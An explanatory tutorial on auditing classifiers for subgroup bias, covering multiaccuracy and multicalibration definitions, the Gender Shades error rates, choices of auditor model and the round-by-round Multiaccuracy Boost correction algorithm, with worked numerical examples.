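# Auditing a classifier for subgroup errors with a model trained on its mistakes

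## Subgroup errors that an average hides

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. Developers train classifiers on past examples and usually judge them by accuracy, the share of new cases they sort correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still be repeatedly wrong about one kind of person if such people are rare, because those errors barely lower its overall accuracy.

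One way to find such groups is to train a second, much simpler model, called the auditor, to predict the classifier's mistakes. Mistakes that the auditor can predict follow a pattern, which identifies a group of people whose scores need correcting. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) turns this into an algorithm called Multiaccuracy Boost, which alternates audits and corrections until the auditor finds no more predictable mistakes.

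### Scores, labels and residuals

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the chance that each borrower x will repay. The model's estimate is a score f(x) between 0 and 1. We call this model, which is the one being audited, the predictor. The true label y(x), which the lender learns later, is 1 if the borrower repaid (the positive label) and 0 if not. Rounding the score gives the classification, so 0.8 counts as a prediction of repayment and 0.4 as a prediction of default.

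The residual is the score minus the label, f(x) − y(x). A borrower who scored 0.8 and repaid has a residual of −0.2, and one who scored 0.8 and defaulted has a residual of +0.8. A negative residual means the score was too low. One residual is weak evidence of an error, because even when 0.8 is exactly the right score, one borrower in five defaults. But if the residuals in a large group average −0.35, the predictor underrates that group by 35 percentage points, and chance is not a good explanation.

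The auditor must look for subgroup errors in held-out data, using a set of labelled examples (the audit set) that played no part in training the predictor. A flexible model can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its residuals on those cases can be close to zero even if it predicts badly for new people.

Suppose the lender holds out 10,000 past borrowers and the predictor classifies 94 percent of them correctly, which leaves 600 errors. Of these borrowers, 400 are self-employed and under thirty. The predictor scores each of them at 0.4 and so classes them all as defaulters, but 300 of them repaid. This group therefore accounts for half of the errors, though it is only 4 percent of the borrowers. The error rate for everyone else is about 3 percent.

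### Why a list of groups is not enough

The obvious remedy is to compute the error rate separately for each group that somebody worries about. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this for three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran the programs as Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered them in the spring of 2017. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9 to 93.7 percent. The error rates, in percent, looked very different once they split the faces by group:

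| Program | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 0.3 |

IBM's error rate was 34.4 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A check by gender alone or by skin type alone would have found an error rate no higher than 22.4 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but accounted for well over half of each program's errors.

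Averages can hide a subgroup disparity completely, even when an audit checks each attribute separately. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2018) describes a population split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender, and a classifier that gives the positive label only to black men and white women. Half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people get the positive label. Checking race alone or gender alone therefore shows no disparity, although black women never get the positive label and white women always do.

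Checking combinations of attributes as well soon becomes unmanageable by hand. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, or 262,144 groups for 18 attributes. There is also no reason to check only legally protected attributes, since a hand-made list could easily omit a group such as self-employed people under thirty. With 50 yes-or-no features, combinations of exactly four define about 3.7 million groups.

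Checking a list of groups also requires a record of who belongs to each group. Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own collection, partly because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the people in an existing US government benchmark. A dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels. Most data sets lack such labels. Kim and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face images, but could not compute its error rate by race on those images because CelebA does not record race.

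### Five measures of error

Five quantities recur in this literature. In the formulas, E stands for an average, Pr for a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among those for whom".

**Bias** on a group S is the average residual in the group:

bias(S) = E[ f(x) − y(x) | x in S ]

For the 400 young self-employed borrowers it is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35.

**Classification error** on S is the share of the group whose rounded score, written f̄(x), differs from the label:

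er(S) = Pr[ f̄(x) ≠ y(x) | x in S ]

For the same borrowers it is 300 out of 400, or 75 percent. A group can have bias without classification error, or the reverse. If everyone in a group repays and everyone scores 0.6, the classification error is zero and the bias is −0.4. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite case, in which every member of a group has an even chance of the positive label and the predictor arbitrarily scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The bias is zero on average, but half of the classifications are wrong.

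**Calibration** rules that case out. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases that score v, a fraction v are positive:

E[ y(x) | f(x) = v ] = v, for every score v

If a score is calibrated, 40 percent of the borrowers who score 0.4 should repay. Calibration is a reasonable requirement, but it does little to protect people within a larger group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated on the community, but its creditworthy members would still miss out on loans.

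**Multiaccuracy** extends the demand for low bias to a whole collection of groups at once. Let C, the audit class, be a set of functions c that assign each person a number between −1 and 1. In the simplest case c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A predictor is multiaccurate, with tolerance α, if

E[ c(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) ] ≤ α, for every c in C

The class normally also contains the negative of each function, so that scores that are too low count as well as scores that are too high. Kim and colleagues use this definition, which averages over the whole population rather than just the group, so small groups have little effect. The young self-employed borrowers are 4 percent of the population with a bias of −0.35, so they contribute 0.04 × 0.35 = 0.014. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, but under a tolerance of 0.02 the predictor passes even though it underrates them by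 35 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within each group instead, so the errors of small groups are not scaled down, but their algorithm then needs a minimum group size.

**Multicalibration** asks for calibration inside every group S in the class:

| E[ f(x) − y(x) | x in S and f(x) = v ] | ≤ α, for every S in C and every score v

(The outer bars mark an absolute value, and the full definition exempts a small fraction of each group.) To see what this adds to ordinary calibration, suppose another 600 borrowers also score 0.4 and 100 of them repay. Now 1,000 people score 0.4 and 400 repay, as calibration requires. But the repayment rate is 75 percent among the young self-employed and 17 percent among the rest, so the predictor is calibrated overall and badly wrong about both groups. Multicalibration is stronger than multiaccuracy and harder to achieve.

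### Why nobody can protect every group

Demanding low bias on every possible group amounts to demanding a perfect predictor. For example, in the group of all borrowers who repaid and scored below 1, every member has a negative residual, so the group's bias is negative. The only way to bring it to zero is to score all of them at exactly 1. By the same argument, borrowers who defaulted with a score above 0 need a score of exactly 0. A predictor with no bias on any group must therefore match every person's label. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

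No small sample is enough for that, because if labels can follow any pattern, knowing the labels of 1,000 people in a population of a million does not determine any of the other 999,000 labels. More computing power does not help.

The sample also contains subgroup errors that are due only to chance. If 1,000 borrowers each have an 80 percent chance of repaying, the best possible predictor scores each of them at 0.8, and about 200 still default. The group of defaulters has a bias of +0.8, but finding it is useless because no feature distinguishes them from the borrowers who repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a group that did better than its scores, and ask whether the learning algorithm was lazy or the people were just lucky.

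Their answer is to judge a predictor only on groups that someone could have picked out efficiently from the features. An audit therefore needs a limited audit class, such as all combinations of four features or all small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions). A group is an identifiable subgroup if some function in the class can compute its membership exactly or nearly so. Two questions are enough to identify the self-employed under thirty, but the 200 unlucky defaulters do not qualify, because in general such a group can be described only by listing its members. Identifiable subgroups may overlap and need not be related to race or sex.

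A richer class of subgroups protects more groups, but it also increases the risk of mistaking chance patterns for real ones. Kearns and colleagues criticise an earlier audit method by Zhang and Neill (2016) because it searched over all possible subgroups and so risked fitting noise.

### Boosting and weak agnostic learning

The audit-and-correct loop borrows its structure from boosting, a technique for combining many poor rules into one accurate rule. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) illustrates it with a spam filter. A rule such as "if the email contains 'buy now', call it spam" misses most spam but is better than guessing. A boosting algorithm finds one such rule, gives more weight to the emails it got wrong, finds a new rule that does well on the reweighted emails, and repeats. The final classifier uses a weighted vote of all the rules. Michael Kearns and Leslie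 Valiant had asked whether rules barely better than chance could always be combined into an accurate one, and Schapire proved in 1989 that they could. With the later algorithm AdaBoost (1995), if every rule beats a coin flip by at least γ on its own weighted examples, the error on the training set after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). If the rules are right 60 percent of the time (γ = 0.1), about 230 rounds bring this bound down to 1 percent.

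Classical boosting assumes that some rule in a known class labels every case correctly. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) notes that this rarely holds for real data, because labels are noisy and the class may be too simple to capture the true pattern. The assumption fits a predictor's errors especially badly, since no small decision tree is likely to predict them all. Agnostic learning makes no assumption about how the labels arise and aims only to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. A weak agnostic learner has an even easier task. With labels written as +1 and −1, a rule's correlation with the labels is 1 minus twice its error rate, so guessing gets 0 and a perfect rule gets 1. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines the learner by two numbers,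 a and b. Whenever some function in the class has correlation at least a with the labels, the learner must return a function with correlation at least b, which may be smaller. In an audit, the residuals replace the labels, so if some group in the audit class has enough bias, the learner must return a function that captures at least part of it. This can be computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary regression methods often succeed.

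### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use in fairness. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, were working on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They took an arbitrary function g with values between 0 and 1, possibly a hopelessly complicated one, and a family of simple tests. They proved that there is always a fairly simple function h that none of the tests can tell apart from g, in the sense that

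| E[ c(x) · (h(x) − g(x)) ] | ≤ ε, for every test c

If g is the true labels, h is the predictor and the tests are the audit class, this is multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues confirm that the two notions are exactly equivalent. The theorem guarantees that no test in the family can separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low, although h may still be wrong about many inputs. One of the two proofs constructs h by a procedure much like boosting. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, later used a form of calibration from the fairness literature to strengthen the 2009 result.

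Two teams independently brought subgroup guarantees of this kind into fairness research in 2017. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration and used the 2009 algorithm as an introduction to their own. Kearns and colleagues wanted quantities such as the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive) to be equal across a very large set of groups. Both teams showed that finding a group that violates the requirement amounts to weak agnostic learning.

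They disagree about what to require, though. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Accurate risk scores will be higher for that group and may well produce more false positives there. Forcing the false positive rates to be equal would mean giving some people wrong scores on purpose. Kim and colleagues chose accuracy, and multiaccuracy does not require equal error rates.

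Their own contribution in 2018 was to make the audit practical for someone who does not control the model, such as a client of a commercial image-recognition service who can submit cases and read the scores but cannot inspect or retrain the predictor. The client needs only this black-box access, a fairly small audit set, and an off-the-shelf learning method, such as a shallow decision tree, as the auditor.

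## How the auditor finds a biased subgroup

An audit is mostly ordinary regression, with residuals in place of labels as the target.

### One audit, step by step

1. Run the predictor on every case in the audit set and record each score f(x).
2. Compute the residual of each case, f(x) − y(x).
3. Train the auditor on these cases, with the features as input and the residual as the target. The result is a function h that gives any case, old or new, a number between −1 and 1.
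4. Multiply h(x) by the residual for each case and average the products. This average is the violation.
5. Compare the violation with the tolerance α. If it is larger, the predictor fails, and h shows where the errors lie. Otherwise the predictor passes.

Regression works in step 3 because it averages out most of the luck in the residuals and leaves the bias. Least-squares regression picks the function with the smallest average squared distance from its targets, which here are the residuals. If the features do not distinguish between certain people, the function must give them all the same number, and the best such number is their average residual.

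In step 4, a product is positive where h and the residual have the same sign. The violation is therefore large only if h gets the direction of the error right often enough, and it is near zero if h is unrelated to the errors. The measurement is more trustworthy on cases the auditor did not train on, because any regression fits some of the noise in its own data. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, keep a separate validation set for this step. *Multi-Calibration Boosting* (Pfisterer, 2024), the manual of a free software package for the method, describes cross-validation as another option. The software splits the audit set into three parts and predicts the residuals in each part with a model trained on the other two.

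Kim and colleagues define the test formally. Their auditor is a learning algorithm A that takes m labelled cases and returns a function from people to numbers between −1 and 1. Let D be an audit set drawn at random from the population, and let h = A(D; f − y) be the function that A returns after training on the residuals. The predictor passes the audit with tolerance α if

E[ h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) ] ≤ α

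The average is over the whole population, so the figure from step 4 only estimates it. Multiaccuracy requires the same inequality to hold for every function in the audit class, while the audit requires it only for the one function the auditor returns. The two requirements are equivalent if the auditor tries every function in the class and returns the worst, which is feasible for a short list of groups. With other auditors, whether a predictor passes depends on the quality of both the auditor and the predictor.

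Multiaccuracy Boost audits three groups in each round: all cases, those with scores up to 0.5, and those with scores above 0.5. It then keeps the largest violation. Kim and colleagues split the cases this way because false positives and false negatives may have very different causes, even if each cause is simple enough for the auditor to detect.

### A group of one person in ten

Suppose a group G makes up 10 percent of the population. The predictor gives every member of G a score of 0.2, but 60 percent of them have the positive label. The predictor is unbiased outside G.

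An audit set of 1,000 people that mirrors this population contains 100 members of G. The 60 with a positive label each have a residual of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the other 40 each have a residual of +0.2. The residuals sum to −48 + 8 = −40, so the average residual, which is the bias on G, is −0.4. Since 0.2 rounds down to a negative classification, the predictor also misclassifies the 60 members with a positive label.

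The simplest function that detects this equals −1 on G and 0 everywhere else. The minus sign makes the violation positive when scores are too low. The products add up to +40, and dividing by the total number of people, 1,000, gives a violation of 0.04. The predictor therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.05 and fails at 0.02.

The same arithmetic works for any group. If a group has share γ of the population and bias b, the function that equals 1 or −1 on the group, whichever sign fits, has a violation of γ·|b|. If the predictor passes an audit that includes this function, then γ·|b| ≤ α, and so

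|b| ≤ α/γ

With α = 0.05, the bias on a group of one in ten can reach 0.5, which is why the audit misses G. With α = 0.02, it can reach only 0.2. But for a group of one in fifty, α = 0.02 allows a bias of 1, the largest possible, so the audit does not protect that group at all. Ruling out biases above 0.05 requires α = 0.005 for every group of one in ten and α = 0.0005 for every group of one in a hundred.

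### Why the size of h matters

A regression would return its best prediction of the residual on G, which is −0.4, rather than −1. The violation is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016, so the predictor passes at α = 0.02. The verdict changes from fail to pass only because the values of h are smaller, even though the auditor has found exactly the right group and estimated its bias correctly.

Ye and Li remove this dependence by dividing the violation by the root-mean-square size of h (the square root of the average of its squared values):

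| E[ h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) ] | / √E[ h(x)² ]

Doubling h doubles both the top and the bottom, so the ratio stays the same. For the function that returns −0.4 on G, the bottom is √(0.1 × 0.16) = 0.126, and the ratio is 0.016/0.126 = 0.126. Other functions that single out G give the same result:

| Value of h on G (0 elsewhere) | Violation | Root-mean-square size of h | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|---|
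| −1 | 0.040 | 0.316 | 0.126 |
| −0.4 | 0.016 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| −0.2 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.126 |

The last row can easily occur in practice. Many regression methods shrink their predictions towards zero to avoid fitting noise. With 100 members of G in the audit set, moderate shrinkage halves the fitted value from −0.4 to −0.2, which also halves the violation.

Ye and Li argue that a tolerance has no clear meaning unless the size of h is fixed, because scaling h scales the violation by the same factor. The 2018 definition limits h to the range from −1 to 1, which stops an auditor from inflating the violation, but a regression whose predictions are too close to zero can still understate it. Ye and Li's procedure still chooses among candidate functions by their unnormalised violations, and normalises only the chosen function's violation before comparing it with α.

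A tolerance set for one scale doesn't apply to another. For a single group with share γ and bias b, the normalised violation is |b|·√γ, so a classifier that passes at tolerance α has a bias of at most α/√γ. If the auditor returns the average residual without normalising it, the violation is γ·b² and the limit is √(α/γ). With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the largest bias that can pass is 6 percentage points with normalisation, 20 points with a function that equals ±1, and 45 points with a raw regression. Normalisation also makes bias in small groups easier to detect, because the violation scales with the square root of the group's share rather than the share itself.

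Software defaults raise the same issue. Pfisterer gives a default tolerance of 0.0001. On the scale of a raw regression, this would catch a bias of about 3 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. By default, the package also measures the violation only within the range of scores under audit, whereas the 2018 algorithm averages over everyone. If half of the population scores below 0.5, then G makes up 20 percent of that half, and the violation of the ±1 function rises from 0.04 to 0.08, which makes the same α a stricter test.

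### Choosing the auditor

The simplest auditor fits one constant, the average residual, to each group on a list. This amounts to checking the list by hand, so the auditor cannot discover a group that isn't on it.

Ridge regression predicts the residual as a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights, which keeps it stable when there are many features and few cases. It can detect scores that are too low for younger people, or for people who combine several traits that each push the residual the same way. But a weighted sum cannot capture a pure interaction. In the population from Kearns and colleagues, which is split evenly by race and gender, scores might be 0.4 too high for black men and white women and 0.4 too low for everyone else. Neither race nor gender would then be correlated with the residual on its own, so no weighted sum of the two would be either. The auditor would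 need an extra feature for the combination of race and gender.

A shallow decision tree can represent combinations directly. Kim and colleagues used trees of depth five on income data. Such a tree sorts people into at most 32 groups, each defined by up to five yes-or-no questions, and predicts the average residual in each. The groups are easy to read off, and nobody has to list them beforehand. But the usual algorithm adds one question at a time, keeping whichever improves the prediction most. In the race-and-gender example, no first question improves the prediction, so the algorithm may never find the biased groups, which take two questions to define.

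Kernel regression predicts the residual of a new case from the residuals of similar cases. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, use a similarity measure k(x, x′) that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Their auditor is, up to a constant factor,

h(x) = average over the audit set of k(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ))

Long and colleagues prove that this function has the largest violation in a very rich class, namely all functions up to a fixed size built from the similarity function k. The auditor can therefore compute the worst function directly, and a classifier that passes the audit can fail to be multiaccurate for that class only because of sampling error. Decision trees have no such formula, so an auditor that uses them has to search and may miss the worst group. The user still has to choose how quickly similarity falls off with distance.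 Long and colleagues choose the setting whose predictions correlate best with the errors on held-out parts of the data.

An artificial data set of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, illustrates how the auditor works. A logistic regression, which can only separate the two with a straight line, classified 85 percent of the points correctly. Most of its errors were in the middle, where the crescents interlock. The auditor's output had a correlation of 0.83 with the errors on test points.

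This number depends more on the data than on the auditor. The crescents barely overlap, so almost every error is predictable from a point's position. People's outcomes are much less predictable. In the example of G, suppose that everyone outside the group also scores 0.2, and that 20 percent of them are positive. A perfect auditor, which returns exactly −0.4 on G and 0 elsewhere, then has a correlation of only 0.28 with the residuals. The rest of the variation is random, so an auditor with a low correlation may still have found all the predictable error.

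Long and colleagues also compared their kernel method with two others, which use linear models or trees, on eight data sets from the US census. Their method generally left the smallest violations. But they measured violations with functions from their own kernel class, and they acknowledge that the other methods may do better on other classes.

The auditor can also take the predictor's score as an extra input. It then looks for groups such as "self-employed people with scores between 0.3 and 0.4", and can detect a group whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low, even if the two errors cancel out on average. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves what this extra input achieves when a learner repeatedly corrects a predictor. If the learner can add a multiple of any function in the class to the scores, the process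 ends with a multiaccurate predictor. If it can also confine each change to an interval of scores, the result is multicalibrated once the final scores are rounded into bins. This stronger guarantee requires the learner to choose from a richer class, which makes the learning problem harder.

The auditor can also be trained to predict the slope of the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, instead of the residual. Kim and colleagues did this with a ridge regression in their tests on face images. The slope is −1/f(x) for a positive case and 1/(1 − f(x)) for a negative one. A positive case with a score of 0.05 has a residual of −0.95 but a slope of −20, so confident mistakes influence the fit much more. The slopes average −2.5 in G, but would average only −1.6 in a group with the same bias of −0.4 and scores of 0.5. Kim and colleagues smoothed slopes above 10 or below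 −10 to keep a few extreme cases from dominating the fit.

### How much the choice matters in simulations

Ye and Li compared constants, linear models and trees as auditors on simulated people. Each person has five continuous features and two yes-or-no features for gender and ethnicity. The outcome, a number rather than a label, depends on the continuous features partly through curves and products, and it differs between the four combinations of gender and ethnicity. Ye and Li audited a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). They let each auditor correct the scores repeatedly, then measured the remaining bias in each group.

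When the auditors had all seven features but were not set up to treat the four groups separately, the constant auditor barely helped because it could only shift all scores within a range by the same amount. The linear and tree auditors reduced both the bias and the prediction error much more.

The constant auditor removed far more bias once Ye and Li split the data into the four groups, because a single shift for each group was then most of the correction needed. It still did little to reduce the prediction error, since it could not correct differences within a group. It also had nothing to correct when the predictor was a linear model that already included gender and ethnicity, because fitting such a model by least squares brings the average residuals along those features to zero.

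The auditor's flexibility mattered, and so did whether it had information about the groups. Dividing the scores into more ranges made little difference.

In another test, Ye and Li looked at subgroups with curved boundaries in two of the continuous features, which no simple list of subgroups would include. Constant and linear auditors helped little, while trees substantially reduced both bias and error. They advise building the audit class around the groups of interest if these are known, and otherwise using a flexible auditor such as a tree. This is a sensible default, but the evidence comes from a single simulated design with seven features. With hundreds of features and a small audit set, a flexible auditor could fit many more chance patterns.

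### Features for auditing images

An auditor can use the features in a loan application directly, but a single pixel in a photograph contains almost no information about who is in the picture. An auditor for images therefore needs a short numerical summary of each image. Kim and colleagues tested three such summaries in their audit of the gender classifier trained on CelebA.

One of the three image representations came from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from that list. The other two came from the last and second-to-last layers of the gender classifier. These layers contain the information the classifier uses to judge gender, so they might also help explain its mistakes. An autoencoder is not trained for any one task and has to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the image, including skin colour.

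They ran the test on photographs from LFW+a, which has a mix of people similar to CelebA's, and on the photographs of parliamentarians from *Gender Shades*. The table shows the percentage of faces misclassified after they used the auditor's findings to correct the scores. The last column covers black women in LFW+a and darker-skinned women among the parliamentarians.

| Photographs | Summary given to the auditor | Everyone | Women | Men | Black or darker-skinned women |
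|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Autoencoder | 4.1 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| LFW+a | Last layer | 4.9 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| LFW+a | Second-to-last layer | 4.5 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Parliamentarians | Autoencoder | 3.9 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Parliamentarians | Last layer | 4.3 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Parliamentarians | Second-to-last layer | 5.1 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 17.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder works best, although the other two are competitive. It had the lowest error rate for women in both collections, but the highest for men. Its overall error rate of 4.1 percent on LFW+a also looks like a mistake. Women make up 21 percent of that collection, so error rates of 11.3 percent for women and 3.2 percent for men would give about 4.9 percent overall, which is no better than the result for the classifier's own layers.

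Some of the differences also amount to only a few photographs. The parliamentarian test set contained 415 people, of whom about 88 were darker-skinned women. The three error rates in the last column correspond to 11, 12 and 15 mistakes, so the autoencoder led to only one fewer mistake than the last layer. The test supports the weaker conclusion that all three summaries carry enough information for a useful audit. The autoencoder still has a practical advantage, because a client who can only submit images and read scores can't access the classifier's layers.

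### Reading the auditor's output

Developers who do not know which group a model performs worst on may gain little by collecting more training data at random. They can use the function h to decide where to look, since a large positive or negative value of h(x) means the auditor predicts that the score for x is wrong.

If the auditor is a decision tree, people can read the conditions that define each group. They can't interpret the weights of a ridge regression on an autoencoder's encoding of the images, so Kim and colleagues instead sorted the parliamentarians' test photographs by the absolute value of h and looked at both ends of the list.

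In the first round, the three photographs with the largest values all showed women, some black and some white. The photographs with values closest to zero all showed men in suits, which suggests that the classifier treated a suit as strong evidence that someone is a man. Kim and colleagues then corrected the scores once and ran the audit again. This time the photographs with the largest values all showed dark-skinned women. The first audit had found the broad error on women, and after the correction removed part of it, the second found the narrower group with the worst errors.

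This interpretation comes from looking at a handful of pictures, and someone else might have noticed something other than the suits. It helps that *Gender Shades* had already reported high error rates for the same groups. Without such figures, a pattern in the top-ranked cases is better treated as a hypothesis, which the auditor can check by labelling a sample of the suspected group and computing the classifier's error rate on it.

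The ranking shows where errors are common, not which individual scores are wrong. In the example, every member of G gets −0.4, including the 40 percent whose negative classification is correct. A value near zero means only that the auditor has found no consistent error among similar cases, so the score may still be wrong. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, so anyone who ranks cases this way should check the sign of h as well.

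To find biased subgroups, the software that Pfisterer documents includes a function that adds up the absolute values of the auditor's predictions for each case over all rounds. The total shows how strongly the whole procedure affected that case. Checking a single round would miss a group that the auditor finds only in later rounds, such as the dark-skinned women.

### Finding a group without its label

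In the face tests, the auditor had no race or gender labels, but it could still find dark-skinned women because the autoencoder's numbers reflect skin colour and other visible traits. An auditor can work without a column that records group membership, as long as membership can be inferred at least roughly from the features it does have.

The auditor can often detect the bias using a group that only roughly matches G. Suppose that no feature records membership of G, but one group in a decision tree contains four fifths of G, or 8 percent of the population, along with people outside G who make up another 4 percent. If the members of G in this tree group have the same average residual as G overall, and the others average zero, the tree group's average residual is −0.4 × 8/12, or about −0.27. The function that equals −1 on the tree group then has a violation of 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.032. This is less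 than the 0.04 for G itself but still above α = 0.02, so the predictor fails.

Sometimes an auditor wants to check a particular group, such as an ethnic minority, but privacy law forbids recording membership or nobody collected it. A common workaround in health care and finance is a proxy, a model that guesses membership from other features. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, work out how much an audit of the proxy group says about the real one. They assume one data set with features and outcomes, and another with features and group membership, but none with all three. The second data set gives the proxy's error rate e, the share of people whose membership it gets wrong. If M is the predictor's mean squared error, then

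violation on the true group ≤ violation on the proxy group + min( e, √(M·e) )

The two violations can differ only because of people the proxy puts in the wrong group, and each of these people can shift the average by at most 1 divided by the population size. The square-root term gives a tighter limit when the predictor's squared error is smaller than the proxy's error rate, because the residuals of these people then tend to be small.

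The bound is weak for the tree group above. That group leaves out 2 percent of the population who belong to G and includes 4 percent who do not, so e = 0.06. The violation on G could then be as high as 0.032 + 0.06 = 0.092, although it is actually 0.04. Dividing 0.092 by G's 10 percent share of the population gives a possible bias of 0.92, so the bound rules out almost nothing. If a proxy misplaces only 1 percent of people, the extra term adds at most 10 percentage points to the possible bias on G. A proxy can therefore show that a group's bias is small only if the proxy's errors are few compared with the size of the group, although a much less accurate proxy may be enough to detect a bias.

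The audit finds nothing if the features contain no information about the group. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) illustrates this with simulations in which language models' confidence scores are too high for one subgroup and too low for another, so that the errors cancel at every score. An auditor given only the score finds nothing wrong, as it would with the 1,000 borrowers who scored 0.4 and repaid 40 percent of the time. A ridge regression with a separate indicator for each combination of score and subgroup can detect the difference.

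Ye and Li saw the same failure when they withheld gender and ethnicity from both the predictor and the auditor. Their design specifies no link between these traits and the five remaining features, so neither model could infer the traits from those features. Every auditor left the group biases almost unchanged, including the trees that had done best in the other tests.

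## Correcting the predictor round by round

When an audit fails, Multiaccuracy Boost uses the auditor's function h to adjust the scores and then audits them again.

### The algorithm

The user supplies the original predictor f₀, an auditor, a tolerance α and a step size η (the Greek letter eta), which sets how far one correction can move a score. Kim and colleagues specify these steps:

1. Score every case with f₀ and divide the cases by their original classification, into those with scores up to 0.5 and those with scores above 0.5. This division never changes, even if a later correction moves a score across 0.5.
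2. Take a fresh audit set and compute the residuals of the current predictor. Train the auditor three times: on all cases, on the low-scoring half and on the high-scoring half. (The "halves" need not be equal in size.)
3. Compute the violation of each of the three functions. Keep the function h with the largest violation, along with the set S on which the auditor found it, which is either everyone or one of the halves.
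4. If the largest violation is at most α, stop and return the current predictor.
5. Otherwise multiply the odds of every score in S by exp(−η·h(x)) and go back to step 2.

The odds of a score f are f/(1 − f), so a score of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. The update lowers the odds where h is positive, because the scores there are too high, and raises them where h is negative. Any positive odds correspond to a score between 0 and 1, so no correction can push a score out of range.

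On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes a subtraction, and the corrections simply add up. After T rounds,

log-odds of f_T(x) = log-odds of f₀(x) − η · (sum of h(x) over the rounds in which S contained x)

The same correction moves middling scores much more than extreme ones. With η = 1 and h(x) = −1, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.73, but a score of 0.99 only rises to 0.996. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 never move, since their odds are zero or infinite. Correcting them requires first moving them slightly inwards. Long and colleagues instead multiply the score itself by exp(−η·h(x)), which could take it above 1, so their version would also need a cap.

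Few users have a fresh audit set for every round. The package Pfisterer documents reuses the same data by default, but it can split the data into one part per round or draw a new random resample for each round.

### Why the low and high scores get separate audits

An auditor that checks only the average error across a group can miss errors that run in opposite directions. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population. The classifier gives half of its members a score of 0.2, although 60 percent of them are positive, and the other half a score of 0.8, although only 40 percent of them are positive. The biases are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero, so an auditor that uses only group membership detects no bias in the group.

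Among the low-scoring cases, the function that equals −1 on the group has a violation of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The loop can therefore raise the low scores in one round and lower the high scores in another. No single shift for the whole group would help, because it would correct one half and make the other worse.

Kim and colleagues also use the division to protect cases that f₀ already classifies correctly, and their theorem about this protection depends on the division. For example, the auditor can search the cases that f₀ classifies as positive for a reason to lower their scores, without changing the scores of any other cases.

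### Why black-box access is enough

Every step uses the predictor only through its scores. The division in step 1 uses f₀(x), the residuals use f₀(x) and the label, and the corrections come from functions the auditor trained on the audit set. The auditor doesn't need access to the predictor's weights, its training data or the method that produced it.

The corrected predictor is f₀ plus a list of stored functions. To score a new person, the user calls f₀ once, evaluates each stored function on that person's features, and applies the sum to the log-odds. If the auditor is a small decision tree, fifty rounds add fifty small trees to the calculation.

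The method needs no assumption about how the predictor was built. Kim and colleagues allow for a predictor deliberately built to misclassify one group while appearing fair overall. The audit treats it the same as one that acquired those errors by accident, and catches the errors if the auditor can identify the group.

### The example, corrected

In the worked audit, the group G made up a tenth of the population. The predictor scored everyone in G at 0.2, but 60 percent of them were positive. The function that equals −1 on G had a violation of 0.04, so the predictor failed the audit at a tolerance of 0.02.

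With η = 1, the correction multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72), raising them from 0.25 to 0.68. The score is now 0.405. The bias on G is −0.195 and the violation is 0.0195, just under the tolerance, so the second audit passes and the loop stops after one correction.

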